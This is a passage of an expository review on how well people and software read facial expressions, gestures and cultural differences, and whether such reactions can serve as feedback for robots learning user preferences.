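Strong reactions can also mislead. In an experiment that Hoque, McDuff and Picard reported in 2012, participants struggled with an online form designed to be frustrating. They smiled in 90% of cases, although they said afterwards that the task had frustrated them. When the researchers asked people to act frustrated, 90% of the performances contained no smile. A program trained on those performances would therefore have learned to associate frustration with not smiling.

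When other people watched the smiles that occurred during the frustrating task, they identified them less accurately than they would have by guessing, presumably because they assumed that a smile means pleasure. The researchers also trained a program on how smiles developed over time, and it distinguished frustrated from delighted smiles with 92% accuracy.

This is one of the best results for software, and it suggests that the timing of a smile contains information that people overlook. But the program had to distinguish only two situations, and it learned from examples of both. People move differently when filling in a form than when watching a video, so the program may have partly learned to recognize the task instead of the feeling. The figure also leaves out the many other reasons for smiling. A user may smile while greeting a robot, laughing at it or talking to somebody else, and the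 program would have to label each of these smiles as frustration or delight.

The judo studies covered only winners, but in 2012 Aviezer, Trope and Todorov compared winners with losers, using photographs of tennis players who had just won or lost a point. People could tell the winners from the losers when they saw only the bodies, but not when they saw only the faces.

Viewers who saw the whole player thought the face itself looked positive or negative. When the researchers put losers' faces on winners' bodies and vice versa, people's impressions of the faces shifted to match the bodies. So viewers believed they were reading the face when much of their information came from the body.

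The researchers used still photographs, which leave out timing, and the emotions were very intense. Few people will react to a robot as strongly as a professional tennis player reacts to a crucial point. Even so, the experiment is evidence that stronger reactions are not always easier to interpret. It also suggests that a camera should record fists, shoulders and posture as well as the face.

### What context adds

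The tennis photographs are one example of a broader effect. In *Interactions between faces and visual context in emotion perception*, Steward, Mewton and colleagues combined 1,020 results from 37 articles, with 3,198 participants. Participants saw a face together with a body or a scene, and labelled the emotion in either the face or its context. The face and the context each had a large influence on how people labelled the other, averaging more than 1.2 standard deviations.

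The influence was larger when the face and the context suggested different emotions, and it also depended on how clearly each one signalled an emotion. After accounting for both factors, Steward and colleagues found that faces changed people's labels no more than bodies alone or bodies together with scenes did. This counts against psychologists' long-held assumption that we perceive other people's emotions mainly through their faces.

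The meta-analysis measured what people perceive and did not test whether they were right. Context can make a judge more or less accurate. If someone is watching a robot and frowns because the sun is in her eyes, a judge who can see the sun is less likely to mistake the frown for disapproval. If she smiles with relief because the robot has dropped a box she wanted to get rid of, a judge who knows about the drop could mistake the smile for embarrassment.

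Information about what a robot has just done is usually available, but giving it to the robot's decoder makes the feedback circular. Suppose the decoder sees both a dropped box and the owner's face, and outputs "disapproval". It may have based that output entirely on the box, because people in its training data disliked seeing things dropped. The robot would then be learning what people in general think, which it could have learned without a camera, and would miss the occasional owner who disagrees.

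One way to check for this is to give the decoder the event without the face and see how much accuracy it loses. Another is to test it on people who reacted to the same event but had different opinions of it, such as viewers of the same commercial. Buck's method avoids the problem more simply. The judges know what types of slide there are but can't see which one the sender is looking at, so any success has to come from the sender's reactions.

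### From posed faces to spontaneous ones

Developers of expression software usually start with a large set of pictures or videos labeled with words such as "happy" or "angry". They train a program on some of them and test it on the rest. Independent researchers can then run the finished program on a new set to see whether it is still as accurate. The result depends heavily on whether the people in the new set were posing.

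In 2020, Dupré, Krumhuber and colleagues published a test of how well eight commercial programs recognized happiness, sadness, anger, fear, surprise and disgust in 937 videos. The videos came from one collection of posed expressions and one of spontaneous expressions, and both covered all six emotions. The programs' overall accuracy ranged from 48% to 62%, compared with about 17% for random guessing. People were more accurate overall, though the two best programs came close to human accuracy on the posed expressions. The programs were consistently less accurate on the spontaneous expressions.

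A posed face is easier to label because the person making it wants others to recognise it. People also read posed and spontaneous expressions differently, according to *Emotions Are Perceived Differently From Posed and Spontaneous Facial Expressions* (Cong, Yurdum and colleagues, 2025). A program's high score on actors' faces is therefore weak evidence of how well it would read someone who is simply watching a robot.

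Tcherkassof and Dupré used a stricter test by comparing judgements with what the people in the videos said they had felt. They asked 1,383 viewers to judge their 232 videos and also ran the videos through Affdex, a commercial expression classifier. Both the viewers and the program were poor at inferring those feelings, and the researchers concluded that automatic tools for recognising emotions from faces should be questioned. Since the viewers also did badly, it is more likely that the faces contained too little information than that the software was at fault. A program might still find patterns that people miss, as Hoque and colleagues' program did with smiles.

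These programs are now old, and researchers have begun to test how well newer vision-language models read faces. These models are general-purpose AI systems that can answer questions about images. In 2025, Nelson and colleagues published a test of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Experimental and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on NimStim, a standard set of photographs of actors posing expressions. GPT-4o and Gemini matched or exceeded human performance, although all three often mislabelled fear.

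That is a real advance in recognising poses, especially since nobody built these models specifically to read faces. Newer models would probably do at least as well. But the photographs only test whether a model can recognise posed expressions, which is easier than reading real reactions. An actor told to look frightened may not be afraid, so even a perfect score would only show that a model can recognise what people mean by a frightened face. To learn whether it could provide feedback for a robot, researchers would have to test it on unselected recordings like those of North and colleagues and compare its answers with the senders' own ratings.

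### Agreeing with annotators and agreeing with the sender

Another problem with collections of spontaneous faces is that many of the people in them were never asked what they felt, so developers pay outside annotators to label each face by sight. A program's "accuracy" is then the share of faces on which it agrees with the annotators. If the annotators misread a face and the program makes the same mistake, its answer counts as correct.

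In a hypothetical set of 100 recordings of people watching a robot, half the people like what they see. Thirty of those who like it smile, and so do 20 of those who don't. Annotators label every smile as approval and everything else as disapproval, so they are right about 60 people: the 30 who like the robot and smile, and the 30 who dislike it and don't. If a program agrees with the annotators on 95 recordings, and its five disagreements are split in proportion to their correct and incorrect labels, it matches 57 of their 60 correct labels and reverses 2 of their 40 mistakes. The program is then right about 59 people.

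| | Agreement with annotators | Agreement with senders |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 100% | 60% |
| Program | 95% | 59% |
| Perfect imitation of the annotators | 100% | 60% |

From the first column alone, a developer would think the problem was nearly solved. Fixing the remaining errors would make the program right about only one more person.

Using several annotators doesn't necessarily help, because they may all make the same mistake. Zaki and colleagues had two trained coders rate the emotion that speakers displayed in silent versions of the videos. The coders' ratings were highly consistent, with a reliability of .94 for happiness and .88 for how positive or negative the speaker looked, where 1 is perfect. But ordinary viewers' ratings of the silent videos correlated only .21 with the speakers' own ratings. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the coders rated each video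 as a whole and the viewers rated it from moment to moment. Still, they illustrate that people can agree closely about how a face looks even when that is only weakly related to what the person feels.

The sender's own rating is a better standard for feedback, but some ways of collecting it can make judges seem more accurate than they are. Zaki and colleagues' speakers rated their feelings while watching the videos of themselves. If a speaker moved the slider up because she saw herself smiling, she would have been using the same evidence as the judges, which would inflate the agreement between their ratings. North and colleagues avoided this problem by collecting ratings immediately after each picture, before the students knew they had been filmed. Cui and colleagues avoided it in the taxi study by using payoffs, which don't depend on what a participant says about her feelings or how she thinks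 she looked.

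## Surveys and comparisons across persons and cultures

Two people can dislike a robot's work equally and still react to it very differently. One may frown at most mistakes while the other hardly reacts or gives an embarrassed smile. A decoder may also read one of them more accurately because it was trained on data from similar people.

Differences in how often people smile are easy to confuse with differences in what their smiles mean. If people in one country smile half as often as people in another, their smiles may still mean the same thing, and a decoder would only need to expect fewer of them. But expecting fewer wouldn't help if their smiles more often meant embarrassment.

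### How expressive people are

Psychologists often measure expressivity by asking people about themselves. James Gross and Oliver John's Berkeley Expressivity Questionnaire (1995) has three subscales and 16 statements, which people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). *Sleep quality and emotional reactivity in patients with borderline personality disorder* explains that Gross and John distinguished the impulse to respond to an event from what the person then does with that impulse. *Dealing with Feelings* used the questionnaire to study how people handle emotion.

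| Subscale | Statements | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative expressivity | 6 | How much unpleasant feelings show | "It is difficult for me to hide my fear" |
| Positive expressivity | 4 | How much pleasant feelings show | "When I'm happy, my feelings show" |
| Impulse strength | 6 | How strong and hard to hide the response is | Statements about strong bodily reactions |

A single total score would hide some of the information a robot needs. Gross and John found that the positive and negative scales correlated at about .50, so many people show one kind of feeling more readily than the other. In the laboratory, the negative scale predicted displays of negative emotion rather than positive ones. Similarly, Zaki and colleagues found that speakers who described themselves as expressive stood out only when telling stories about negative events. A questionnaire might therefore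 help a robot interpret a user's blank face after a mistake, but be of little use for interpreting her smiles.

Kavanagh, Whitehouse and Waller (2024), in *Being facially expressive is socially advantageous*, recorded 52 people on video calls with a stranger who was secretly a researcher. She chatted with them, proposed an unfair split of a bonus and told a feeble joke. Software scored how much the participants' faces moved and how varied the movements were. People who were more expressive while getting to know her also tended to be more expressive while trying to make a good impression (a correlation of .82) and while negotiating over the money (.61).

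The researchers then analysed conversations between 1,315 people in the United States. How much someone's face moved with one partner correlated at .74 with how much it moved with others, and measurements taken at least four months apart correlated at .55. The variety of movements was less stable, at .59 across partners and .36 over time. Expressivity is therefore partly a lasting trait, but the earlier measurement accounts for only about 30% of the later differences between people. Conversations also give people constant reasons to smile at each other, so how expressive someone is with a friend may not predict well how expressive she is when using a machine such as a dishwasher.

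Kavanagh and colleagues had observers watch silent clips and judge, for example, whether a participant disapproved of an unfair offer or found a joke funny, then compared these judgements with the participants' own answers. Observers believed they could read expressive people better, but their judgements of them were no more accurate. With fewer than 50 participants, the study could have missed a modest relationship. Still, a lively face can raise the visibility rate, v, without raising the sign accuracy, c, especially if many of its movements are sociable smiles, and more agreeable people did tend to be more expressive.

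### Women and men

*German version of the Berkeley Expressivity Questionnaire* reports that women score higher than men on all three of the questionnaire's scales. But the difference in how much they smile is modest. *The Contingent Smile* (LaFrance, Hecht and Paluck, 2003) combined several hundred comparisons and found that women smiled more than men by about 0.4 standard deviations, so a randomly chosen woman would smile more than a randomly chosen man about 61% of the time. The gap was 0.46 when people knew that someone was observing them and 0.19 when they didn't, so at least some of it seems to depend on having an audience.

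*A large-scale analysis of sex differences in facial expressions* (McDuff, Kodra and colleagues, 2017) used webcams to record 1,862 people in France, Germany, the UK, the US and China as they each watched ten ads at home. The table gives the share of recordings in which software detected each facial movement. An odds ratio above 1 means the movement was more common in women.

| Movement | Women | Men | Odds ratio |
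|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | 26.0% | 19.7% | 1.43 |
| Inner brow raise | 12.5% | 10.4% | 1.23 |
| Brow furrow | 19.3% | 22.0% | 0.85 |

The odds ratio for smiles corresponds to about 0.2 standard deviations. *Demographic effects on facial emotion expression* reports a similar figure, 0.165, for how strongly people raised their lip corners, and no reliable difference for raised cheeks. Based on the percentages in the table, a viewer's sex explains only about 0.6% of the variation in whether the viewer smiled during an ad. The comparison doesn't show whether women were more expressive or liked the ads more. The software could also account for some of the gap, since its agreement with human coders on smiles differed slightly between the sexes.

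These recordings also show roughly how often people react visibly at home. Viewers smiled in only 22.8% of recordings and furrowed their brows in 20.7%. Many viewers may have had no strong opinion of the ads, so v could be higher for events that matter to them.

### When a still face doesn't mean indifference

Some people's faces move less, or differently, because of a medical condition or disability. Parkinson's disease slows and stiffens movement, including facial movement, and can cause what doctors call a masked face. Someone with this symptom may barely smile even when delighted.

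A decoder trained on non-autistic people may also misread autistic people's expressions. Trevisan, Hoskyn and Birmingham (2018) combined 39 studies in *Facial Expression Production in Autism* and found that autistic participants made facial expressions less often and for less time than non-autistic participants, but not less intensely. Observers also judged their expressions less accurate. A robot that treated a still face as a sign of indifference would therefore misjudge some autistic users, and one that relied on typical expressions could misread them even when their faces moved.

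Depression is harder to interpret because it can change feelings as well as expressions. Girard and McDuff note in *Historical heterogeneity predicts smiling* that currently depressed patients smile less than those who have recovered. A depressed person's still face might correctly indicate that they feel little pleasure, but it wouldn't show that a robot had done its job badly.

Facial paralysis can prevent movement across the whole face or on only one side. The program that Kavanagh and colleagues used counts certain asymmetrical mouth movements as evidence of contempt, so it could misclassify a one-sided smile. Bogart, Tickle-Degnen and Ambady (2012) found that people born with facial paralysis expressed themselves more with their voices and bodies than people who had acquired it later. A decoder that included voice and body movement could interpret some users' reactions more accurately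 than one that used only the face.

Average results are of little use for understanding people with medical conditions that affect how their faces move. Kavanagh and colleagues asked their first group whether they had any such condition, and nobody reported one.

### Display rules in Japan and the United States

The best-known evidence that culture affects expressions comes from Wallace Friesen's 1973 doctoral research, in which he showed stressful films to 25 Japanese and 25 American university students. When they were alone, the two groups made similar expressions. When an experimenter was present, the Japanese students smiled to mask their negative feelings, while the Americans' expressions stayed much the same (Gallant, Mazerolle and colleagues, 2026, *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions*). Psychologists took this as evidence of a Japanese display rule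 against showing negative feelings to people in authority.

Fridlund objected that the Japanese students may have been smiling at the experimenter out of politeness, without masking anything. Friesen's results can't easily separate these explanations, because the smiles would look the same. Later accounts also disagree on what mattered about the audience. Gallant and colleagues describe a high-status experimenter, whereas *Tears of Joy as an Emotional Expression of the Meaning of Life* refers to a stranger. If status mattered, a Japanese user might still frown freely at a household robot. With only 25 students from each country, the experiment is also weak evidence about either population.

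In a much larger survey, summarised by Girard and McDuff, Matsumoto and colleagues (2008) asked 5,361 people in 32 countries what they should do if they felt various emotions in various situations. People in more individualist countries, which place more value on independence, were more likely to approve of showing emotions, especially positive ones. But the survey measured what people considered appropriate, which may differ from how they behave.

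Gallant and colleagues reviewed 21 studies that compared people's expressions directly. All four studies of posed expressions found cultural differences, but six of the studies of spontaneous expressions found none. The reviewers concluded that spontaneous expressions are largely similar across cultures but vary in frequency and intensity. In one study of Olympic athletes, fighters from different cultures reacted similarly when a match ended, but those from less individualist cultures masked their feelings more over the next few seconds. If this pattern holds elsewhere, an observer might do best to focus on the start of a reaction.

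Some differences appear early in life. In a 1998 study that Gallant and colleagues reviewed, American babies produced more Duchenne smiles than Japanese babies, who produced more than Chinese babies. Upbringing also seems to matter. When researchers showed three-year-old girls pictures and gave them vinegar to smell, Chinese girls adopted by families in the United States showed more disgust than girls living in China.

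### Smiling in 31 countries

Webcams have let researchers observe far more people. Girard and McDuff describe an earlier study, by McDuff, Girard and el Kaliouby, of 740,984 people watching ads in 12 countries. People from more individualist countries furrowed their brows more. They also smiled more when watching in market research facilities, but among people watching at home, those from less individualist countries smiled more. A correction for individualism based on one setting could therefore go in the wrong direction in the other.

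For their own study, Girard and McDuff analysed 866,726 people in market research facilities in 31 countries. They calculated the share of each ad during which a person smiled, took that person's highest share, and averaged these within each country. The table gives some of the results, along with what Girard and McDuff call historical heterogeneity, the number of countries from which each population has descended since 1500.

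| Country | Participants | Average share of the ad spent smiling | Source countries since 1500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 897 | 12.5% | 83 |
| Egypt | 13,018 | 10.9% | 2 |
| United Kingdom | 484 | 9.3% | 25 |
| Brazil | 25,795 | 7.8% | 25 |
| China | 135,111 | 3.4% | 1 |
| Japan | 6,874 | 2.8% | 1 |
| India | 332,673 | 2.4% | 3 |
| Indonesia | 82,118 | 1.7% | 2 |

Smiling in recordings correlated at .56 with historical heterogeneity, or how diverse a country's ancestry is. One explanation, given in *Heterogeneity of long-history migration predicts smiling, laughter and positive emotion*, is that people who didn't share a language or customs had to rely more on nonverbal behaviour to get along. That study also found that people in countries with more diverse ancestry reported more smiling and laughter in the Gallup World Poll. The agreement between self-reports and recordings makes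 the link more credible, although Egypt is a striking exception, and it doesn't show that migration caused the difference in smiling.

Girard and McDuff's six country characteristics together explained 47.6% of the variation in average smiling across 31 countries. This doesn't mean they explain nearly half of the differences between individual people. The figure is also somewhat inflated, because six variables can fit 31 averages partly by chance. The standard adjustment for this lowers it to about 35%.

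People in different countries also watched different ads. This avoided language problems and confusing references, but some countries may simply have had funnier ads. Other results vary between studies. Ad viewers from densely populated countries smiled less, whereas an earlier study found that Olympic athletes from such countries were more expressive.

### Whether the same expression means the same thing

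*Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (Cowen et al., 2021) makes a strong case that cultures share patterns of facial expression. Cowen and colleagues used neural networks to identify 16 kinds of expression in 6 million videos from 144 countries, along with the situations in which they occurred, such as weddings, sports and fireworks. About 70% of the pattern of associations between expressions and situations was common to 12 regions of the world. Google Research's *Understanding Contextual Facial Expressions Across the Globe* (2021) reports that even subtle expressions occurred in similar social situations.

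The network learned to label expressions from the judgements of English speakers in India, so it could have missed expressions they didn't recognise. People also choose which videos to upload. The study shows that similar expressions accompany similar events, but it doesn't show what any particular person thought of an event.

Jack and colleagues reached a very different conclusion in *Facial expressions of emotion are not culturally universal* (2012). They showed 15 Western and 15 East Asian observers thousands of computer-generated faces making random movements. Observers chose the emotion that each face seemed to express, if any, and rated its intensity. The researchers used these responses to work out which movements each observer associated with each emotion. The Western observers had a distinct pattern for each of six emotions, whereas the East Asian observers' patterns overlapped,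 especially for surprise, fear, disgust and anger. The East Asian observers also associated intensity more with movements of the eyes.

Both findings could be right, because Cowen and colleagues studied the expressions people make, while Jack and colleagues studied the expressions people expect to see. People in two cultures could make similar faces at a wedding and still differ in what they expect fear to look like. When expressions are used as feedback, the overlaps between fear, disgust and anger matter less than the overlap with surprise, since a surprised user may be pleased.

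Other large studies have found that much of facial expression is shared across cultures, with some local variation. *Cross-Cultural and Cultural-Specific Production and Perception of Facial Expressions of Emotion* (2018) searched 7.2 million images and videos from the internet. It found that, of 16,384 possible combinations of facial movements, 35 were used to express emotion across cultures and eight were used in only some. Gallant and colleagues point out that nobody knows how many of these expressions were posed. *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* (Brooks, Kim and colleagues, 2024) had 5,833 people in six countries imitate photographed expressions and rate what they meant. It identified 28 dimensions of meaning and found strong evidence that 21 were universal.

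Some facial expressions vary by place, much as accents do. University students from Quebec and Gabon posed fear, embarrassment and disgust similarly, but used different muscles for serenity, shame and contempt, according to *Emotion Norms, Display Rules, and Regulation in the Akan Society of Ghana*. Contempt is probably closer to disapproval than fear is, so a decoder that correctly reads the expressions that vary least could still misread one that it needs to detect disapproval.

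### Reading people from another culture

Elfenbein and Ambady (2002), in *On the Universality and Cultural Specificity of Emotion Recognition*, combined 97 studies and found that people recognised emotions across cultures more often than chance, whichever culture was judging the other. People were about 9 percentage points more accurate with members of their own national, ethnic or regional group, but this advantage was smaller between groups that had more contact with each other.

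Matsumoto objected that many of the studies couldn't properly test for an in-group advantage. Suppose, for example, that American judges recognise 80% of American expressions and 70% of Japanese ones, while Japanese judges recognise 70% of American expressions and 60% of Japanese ones. In a study that used only American faces, the Americans would do 10 points better, which might be mistaken for an in-group advantage. But they would also do 10 points better with Japanese faces. The two groups together average 70% on their own group's expressions and 70% on the other group's, so there is no in-group advantage.

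He also argued that a fair test needs faces from both groups to make the same muscle movements. Elfenbein and Ambady replied that this would remove the very differences in expression that may cause the advantage. Their argument is more relevant to a robot, because its users won't match their expressions to each other's. But most of this research used posed expressions, so the accuracy a robot would lose with a foreign user may differ from the 9 points.

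Programs can also read some cultures better than others, even when trained on each one separately. *Investigating the Role of Culture on Negative Emotion Expressions in the Wild* reports that classifiers trained separately on recordings from three cultures were 66% accurate for North Americans, 39% for Filipinos and 37% for Persians. Human annotators also agreed most about the North Americans, with a kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.83, compared with 0.59 for Persians and 0.40 for Filipinos. The researchers suggest that Persians and Filipinos suppress typical signs of negative emotion, but the annotators may have been less familiar with how those groups show it, or the recordings may have differed in other ways.

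Cultures also differ in what people infer from a smile besides emotion. The British Academy's *When did humans start to smile?* reports that observers in some cultures tend to judge the same person as less intelligent when smiling. Someone who expects that judgement has a reason to keep a straight face even when pleased.

### Nods and head shakes

People can see the same head movement clearly and still take it to mean opposite things. In Bulgaria, moving the head from side to side traditionally means yes. In Greece and Turkey, people often say no by tossing the head upwards, which is easy to mistake on camera for the start of a nod.

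In *Motor Signs for "Yes" and "No"* (1972), the linguist Roman Jakobson described how Russian soldiers and Bulgarians misunderstood each other in Bulgaria in 1877–78. The Russians nodded for yes and shook their heads for no, while the Bulgarians used different signs. The soldiers could switch to the Bulgarian signs fairly easily, but then the Bulgarians couldn't tell whether a particular Russian was using his own signs or theirs. A robot given only a person's nationality would have the same difficulty with a Bulgarian who had spent years in London.

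Even in cultures where a nod means yes, people often nod only to show that they are listening. Linguists call such signals backchannels, and they are particularly frequent in Japanese conversation. Suppose a woman listens to a robot propose 100 plans, half of which she likes. She nods at 40 of the plans she likes and, out of attention or politeness, at 30 of those she doesn't. The robot could easily detect her nods, but if it took each one as approval, it would be right 40 times out of 70, or 57% of the time, which is little better than the 50% it would get by assuming she liked every plan.

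A reversed head shake is less of a problem than a nod that shows only attention. If someone always shakes her head at what she likes, an observer who knows this can reliably read the shake as approval. But no matter how well the observer knows her, he can't tell her attentive nods from her approving ones unless they differ in timing or form.

### Correcting for nationality or for the person

The best evidence for adjusting for country when interpreting expressions comes from *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (Cowen, Brooks and colleagues, 2024). The researchers collected 45,231 webcam recordings of people reacting to 2,185 short videos, mainly in North America, Europe and Japan, and trained programs to use people's expressions to predict the average feelings each video produced. A program trained in the United States did worse in Japan, and vice versa. Predictions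 across the two countries improved greatly when the researchers adjusted expressions for each country's average intensity and spread. This suggests that the countries differed more in how strongly people showed their feelings than in what the expressions meant.

But this correction worked on averages over many people. The table shows how much less informative a single person's face was.

| | United States | Japan |
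|---|---|---|
| Correlation with average feelings, using one viewer's face | .26 | .14 |
| Correlation with average feelings, using the average expression of a large audience | .70 | .80 |
| Share of the relevant variation in average expression captured by one viewer | 14.5% | 3.1% |

According to the researchers' formula for combining viewers, about six American or 31 Japanese viewers would capture half of that variation. Much of the rest comes from differences between people in the same country, though some comes from measurement error and from people feeling differently about the same video. The correlations compare each face with other people's feelings, so they don't measure how well a person's face reveals their own.

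The Japanese results are less certain because only 61 people took part. The human annotators were all in the United States and the program's training labels came from India, so the annotators and the program may both have missed expressions that Japanese observers would have noticed. Cowen and colleagues told participants to react expressively, after some people in pilot studies said they had suppressed their reactions. Participants might have been harder to read without this instruction.

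A rough calculation suggests how much a robot could gain by knowing a user's country. In Girard and McDuff's data, country averages had a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points around a mean of about 6. The averages don't show how much people within a country differ, but suppose that the standard deviation within each country is also about 6 points. That is probably conservative, because most people smile very little at ads and a few smile a lot. Country would then account for

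2.5² / (2.5² + 6²) ≈ 0.15,

or 15% of the variation between people. Adjusting for it would reduce the typical error in guessing someone's expressivity by only about 8%. By comparison, the correlation of .74 in Kavanagh and colleagues' conversations implies that knowing how expressive someone was with other partners would reduce the error by about 33%. The two studies used different situations and measures, so the exact figures aren't comparable. But everyone in those conversations was in the United States, and a correction by country would have treated them all the same.

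Nationality is also a crude measure of culture. Gallant and colleagues warn that researchers often use it as a substitute for culture and overlook variation within broad groups such as "East Asian". One of the studies they reviewed found differences in posed expressions even between children from Paris and the French Riviera. Collectivist values, which researchers use to compare countries, also vary among people in the same country. In *Eyes Are Windows to the Chinese Soul*, Chinese participants with more collectivist values were better at using the eyes to tell real smiles from fake ones.

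A country average could still be a reasonable first guess about a new user. A robot in Indonesia might start by expecting fewer smiles than a robot in the United States, and one in Bulgaria should be cautious about reading a head shake as no. But an average can't distinguish a reserved American from an expressive one, or show whether a particular Bulgarian shakes her head to mean yes. To learn this, the robot needs examples of how each user reacts to things they are known to like or dislike.

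## Studies of people reacting to robots and software agents

Most of the senders described so far were watching films, pictures or ads, or talking to other people. A few research groups have instead recorded people while a robot or a program did something for them, then tested how well judges or software could tell what they thought of it. These experiments are the closest to the situation a learning system would face, but most are small, and the robots' mistakes tend to be more blatant than those of a product people would keep at home.

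### Ranking payoffs from a stranger's face

In the taxi study, Cui and colleagues used payoffs as the standard of accuracy and tried hard to make participants care about them. Each participant received $12 in poker chips and spent $4 of it to lease a taxi for each of three sessions. After every session, the researchers added or removed chips to match the taxi's earnings. Participants also chose their taxi's appearance and practised driving beforehand. The program driving the taxi switched at random between three strategies, two of which aimed for roadblocks or parked cars instead of passengers. People with less at stake, or a better driver, would probably react less.

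Before relying on software, six of the researchers tried to read the faces themselves. Each watched one shortened recording of each of the 17 participants next to a replay of the game, in which coloured patches hid what the objects were. A judge could see, for example, that the taxi had just hit something green and how the participant looked at the time. From this, the judges had to rank the three kinds of object by payoff.

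The researchers scored each ranking with Kendall's tau. With three objects, the share of pairs that the judge put in the right order is (1 + tau)/2, where tau is the average score.

| Judge | Average tau | Pairs in the right order | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | .569 | 78% | .004 |
| Second | .294 | 65% | .059 |
| Third | .255 | 63% | .123 |
| Fourth | .216 | 61% | .185 |
| Fifth | .098 | 55% | .319 |
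| Worst | −.176 | 41% | .179 |
| Average of all six | .209 | 60% | .078 |

Only the best judge did significantly better than chance after correcting for six tests. A judge who guessed every time would have an average tau between about −.16 and .16 two times out of three, so luck could explain much of the difference between the other five. The best judge's score is less likely to be luck, and it suggests that the reactions contained enough information to rank the payoffs but that most people couldn't use it. However, the judges weren't typical, because they had designed the experiment and knew what kinds of events to expect.

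The people being watched also differed in how easy they were to read. When Cui and colleagues later ran their program on the same recordings, it mostly did well on the participants the judges had found easy and badly on those they had found difficult. Zaki, Bolger and Ochsner likewise found that accuracy depends heavily on the person being watched. If human judges and a program both fail on the same person, more practice at reading faces in general may not help much. But each comparison used only one recording per person, so some participants may have seemed unreadable because little happened in that part of their game.

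### Smiles, frowns and the seconds after a crash

Two of the researchers then marked every smile, pout, raised eyebrow, frown, nod, head shake and eye-roll in the videos, without seeing the game. Smiles made up a large share of these reactions but were not strongly related to either gains or losses. Cui and colleagues point out that several earlier systems had treated a smile as positive feedback. That rule would have done little better than guessing in the taxi study.

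Frowns and nods were more useful, because frowns tended to follow losses and nods tended to follow gains, most often beginning about 1.5 seconds after the event. In the pasta experiment, by contrast, brow lowering didn't distinguish reactions to the error. This may be partly because the taxi study used human annotators and the pasta experiment used software. People may also frown more at losing money than at a dropped box. Either way, a rule about frowns from one experiment wouldn't be reliable in the other.

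People reacted in very similar ways to hitting a $1 roadblock and a $5 parked car. A single movement could suggest that something bad had happened without showing how bad. This similarity also affected what the program could learn. The researchers simulated six starting points, and the program had the most trouble recovering when it began 90% confident in a ranking that swapped these two penalties. A household robot with the same weakness might learn that its owner dislikes both spilled water and broken glasses, but not which to avoid if it can't avoid both.

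The most successful version of the program used only the seconds after the event, even though some reactions began earlier. These early reactions may have been too irregular to help. However, Cui and colleagues chose this version by trying many combinations of settings on a small dataset, so a different time window might work better for another group of observers.

The researchers also wanted the program to judge the individual moves that led up to each event. A turn towards a passenger, for example, is a good move even though it earns nothing until the taxi arrives. They tried several ways of scoring moves, but the program's predictions on new data were never better than always guessing the average. They suspect a timing problem, since an observer's face looks much the same from one move to the next, even when a good move comes right after a bad one. The faces therefore revealed something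 about outcomes but very little about the moves that produced them, so the taxi would have had to learn which moves were good without that help.

### How the program did on new recordings

Cui and colleagues held back one session from each participant for a final test. The program ranked the payoffs in these sessions significantly better than chance (p = .002). A version trained without the annotators' marks also beat chance, but less convincingly (p = .02). Both had trained on other sessions with the same 17 people, so the test doesn't show how well they would interpret a stranger's reactions.

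The live trials provide some evidence that the program can learn from the face of someone new to it. During the pandemic, the researchers tested it on ten friends at home. These observers weren't paid according to the taxi's results and hadn't practised driving, which probably made their reactions harder to interpret. In nine of the ten trials, the taxi earned more than it would have by driving at random. In seven, it ended up favouring one of the two rankings that put passengers first, which would lead it to drive well. There were six possible rankings, so a random pick would do this about a third of the time. But after one session, the program had become confident in such a ranking in only three trials.

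Fourteen of the original participants also watched a robot arm sort cans and other objects into a recycling bin. The researchers used the program trained on the taxi game to score how positive each viewer's reactions looked, then averaged the scores across viewers to rank eight of the arm's movements. This ranking agreed well with the true one (tau = .70), which is encouraging evidence that such a program can transfer to a different task. However, the program had been trained on these same viewers' faces, and averaging over a group can hide how inaccurate the scores are for each person, as it did in the studies of online ads.

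### Playing alongside an agent

The taxi's observers only watched, but someone working with a robot also reacts to her own successes and mistakes, which makes her face harder to interpret. Candon, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Nonverbal Human Signals Can Help Autonomous Agents Infer Human Preferences*, recorded people by webcam as they played the video game Space Invaders with a computer-controlled partner. The partner came over to help before it had cleared its own side of enemies in one game, and only afterwards in the other. Of the 194 players in the final sample, 116 preferred the late helper, 50 preferred the early one and 28 had no preference.

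The researchers trained four standard types of classifier to predict this preference, first using only the players' survey answers about each game, then adding measurements of facial movement, gaze and head position. The table gives the best macro F1 for each type of classifier.

| Classifier | Survey answers | Survey answers and nonverbal reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | .50 | .56 |
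| Random forest | .52 | .55 |
| Multi-layer perceptron | .51 | .54 |
| K-nearest neighbours | .50 | .47 |

Always predicting the late helper would give an F1 of .25, and guessing in proportion to the players' actual preferences would give .33. Nonverbal reactions therefore added .03 to .06 for three of the classifiers, and the fourth got worse. If accuracy rose by the same amount as F1, those three would predict correctly for about 6 to 12 more of the 194 players.

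Even this small gain may be partly due to chance, because each figure is the best of many attempts. Judging by their description, Candon and colleagues had four ways of presenting the survey answers and 20 ways of presenting the nonverbal measurements. If they tried every combination, the left column shows the best of four scores and the right column the best of 80. The best of 80 will usually be higher, even if faces contain no information. If chance shifts each score independently by about .02, the best of 80 would exceed the best of four by about .03 on average, and two of the three gains are no larger than that.

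The real advantage was probably smaller, since the 80 versions shared most of their data and would have made similar errors. The researchers also tuned the classifiers' settings using survey answers alone, which would have favoured the left column. The faces may well have helped a little, but it isn't possible to tell how much from this experiment.

It also doesn't show how well faces would work by themselves. The survey asked players how much they liked the partner's behaviour in each game, and someone who liked one partner more than the other has nearly answered the question already. A robot that relied on faces to avoid asking questions wouldn't have those answers. In a random forest that also used information about the players and what had happened in the games, the three most important inputs all came from the survey. The most important facial inputs mainly reflected blinking, raised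 outer brows, and lip corners that were stretched or pulled down, and smiling was not prominent among them.

The best result, .60, came from adding game information to the survey answers and reactions. Candon and colleagues see this as support for interpreting faces in context. But the game information could also have predicted preferences without making the faces easier to read. For example, a player might like her partner less for taking over if it had shot many of her enemies, regardless of her facial expression.

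The researchers also excluded 166 of the 360 people they recruited, or 46%, because they withdrew, had a poor internet connection or didn't provide enough usable webcam footage. Not all of these were camera failures, but they suggest how many users a home system could lose before it analyzed anyone's face. Everyone who took part had agreed to let the researchers publish images of them, which may have put off shy people. The scores pool all 194 players, so they don't show whether the classifiers worked equally well for expressive and reserved people.

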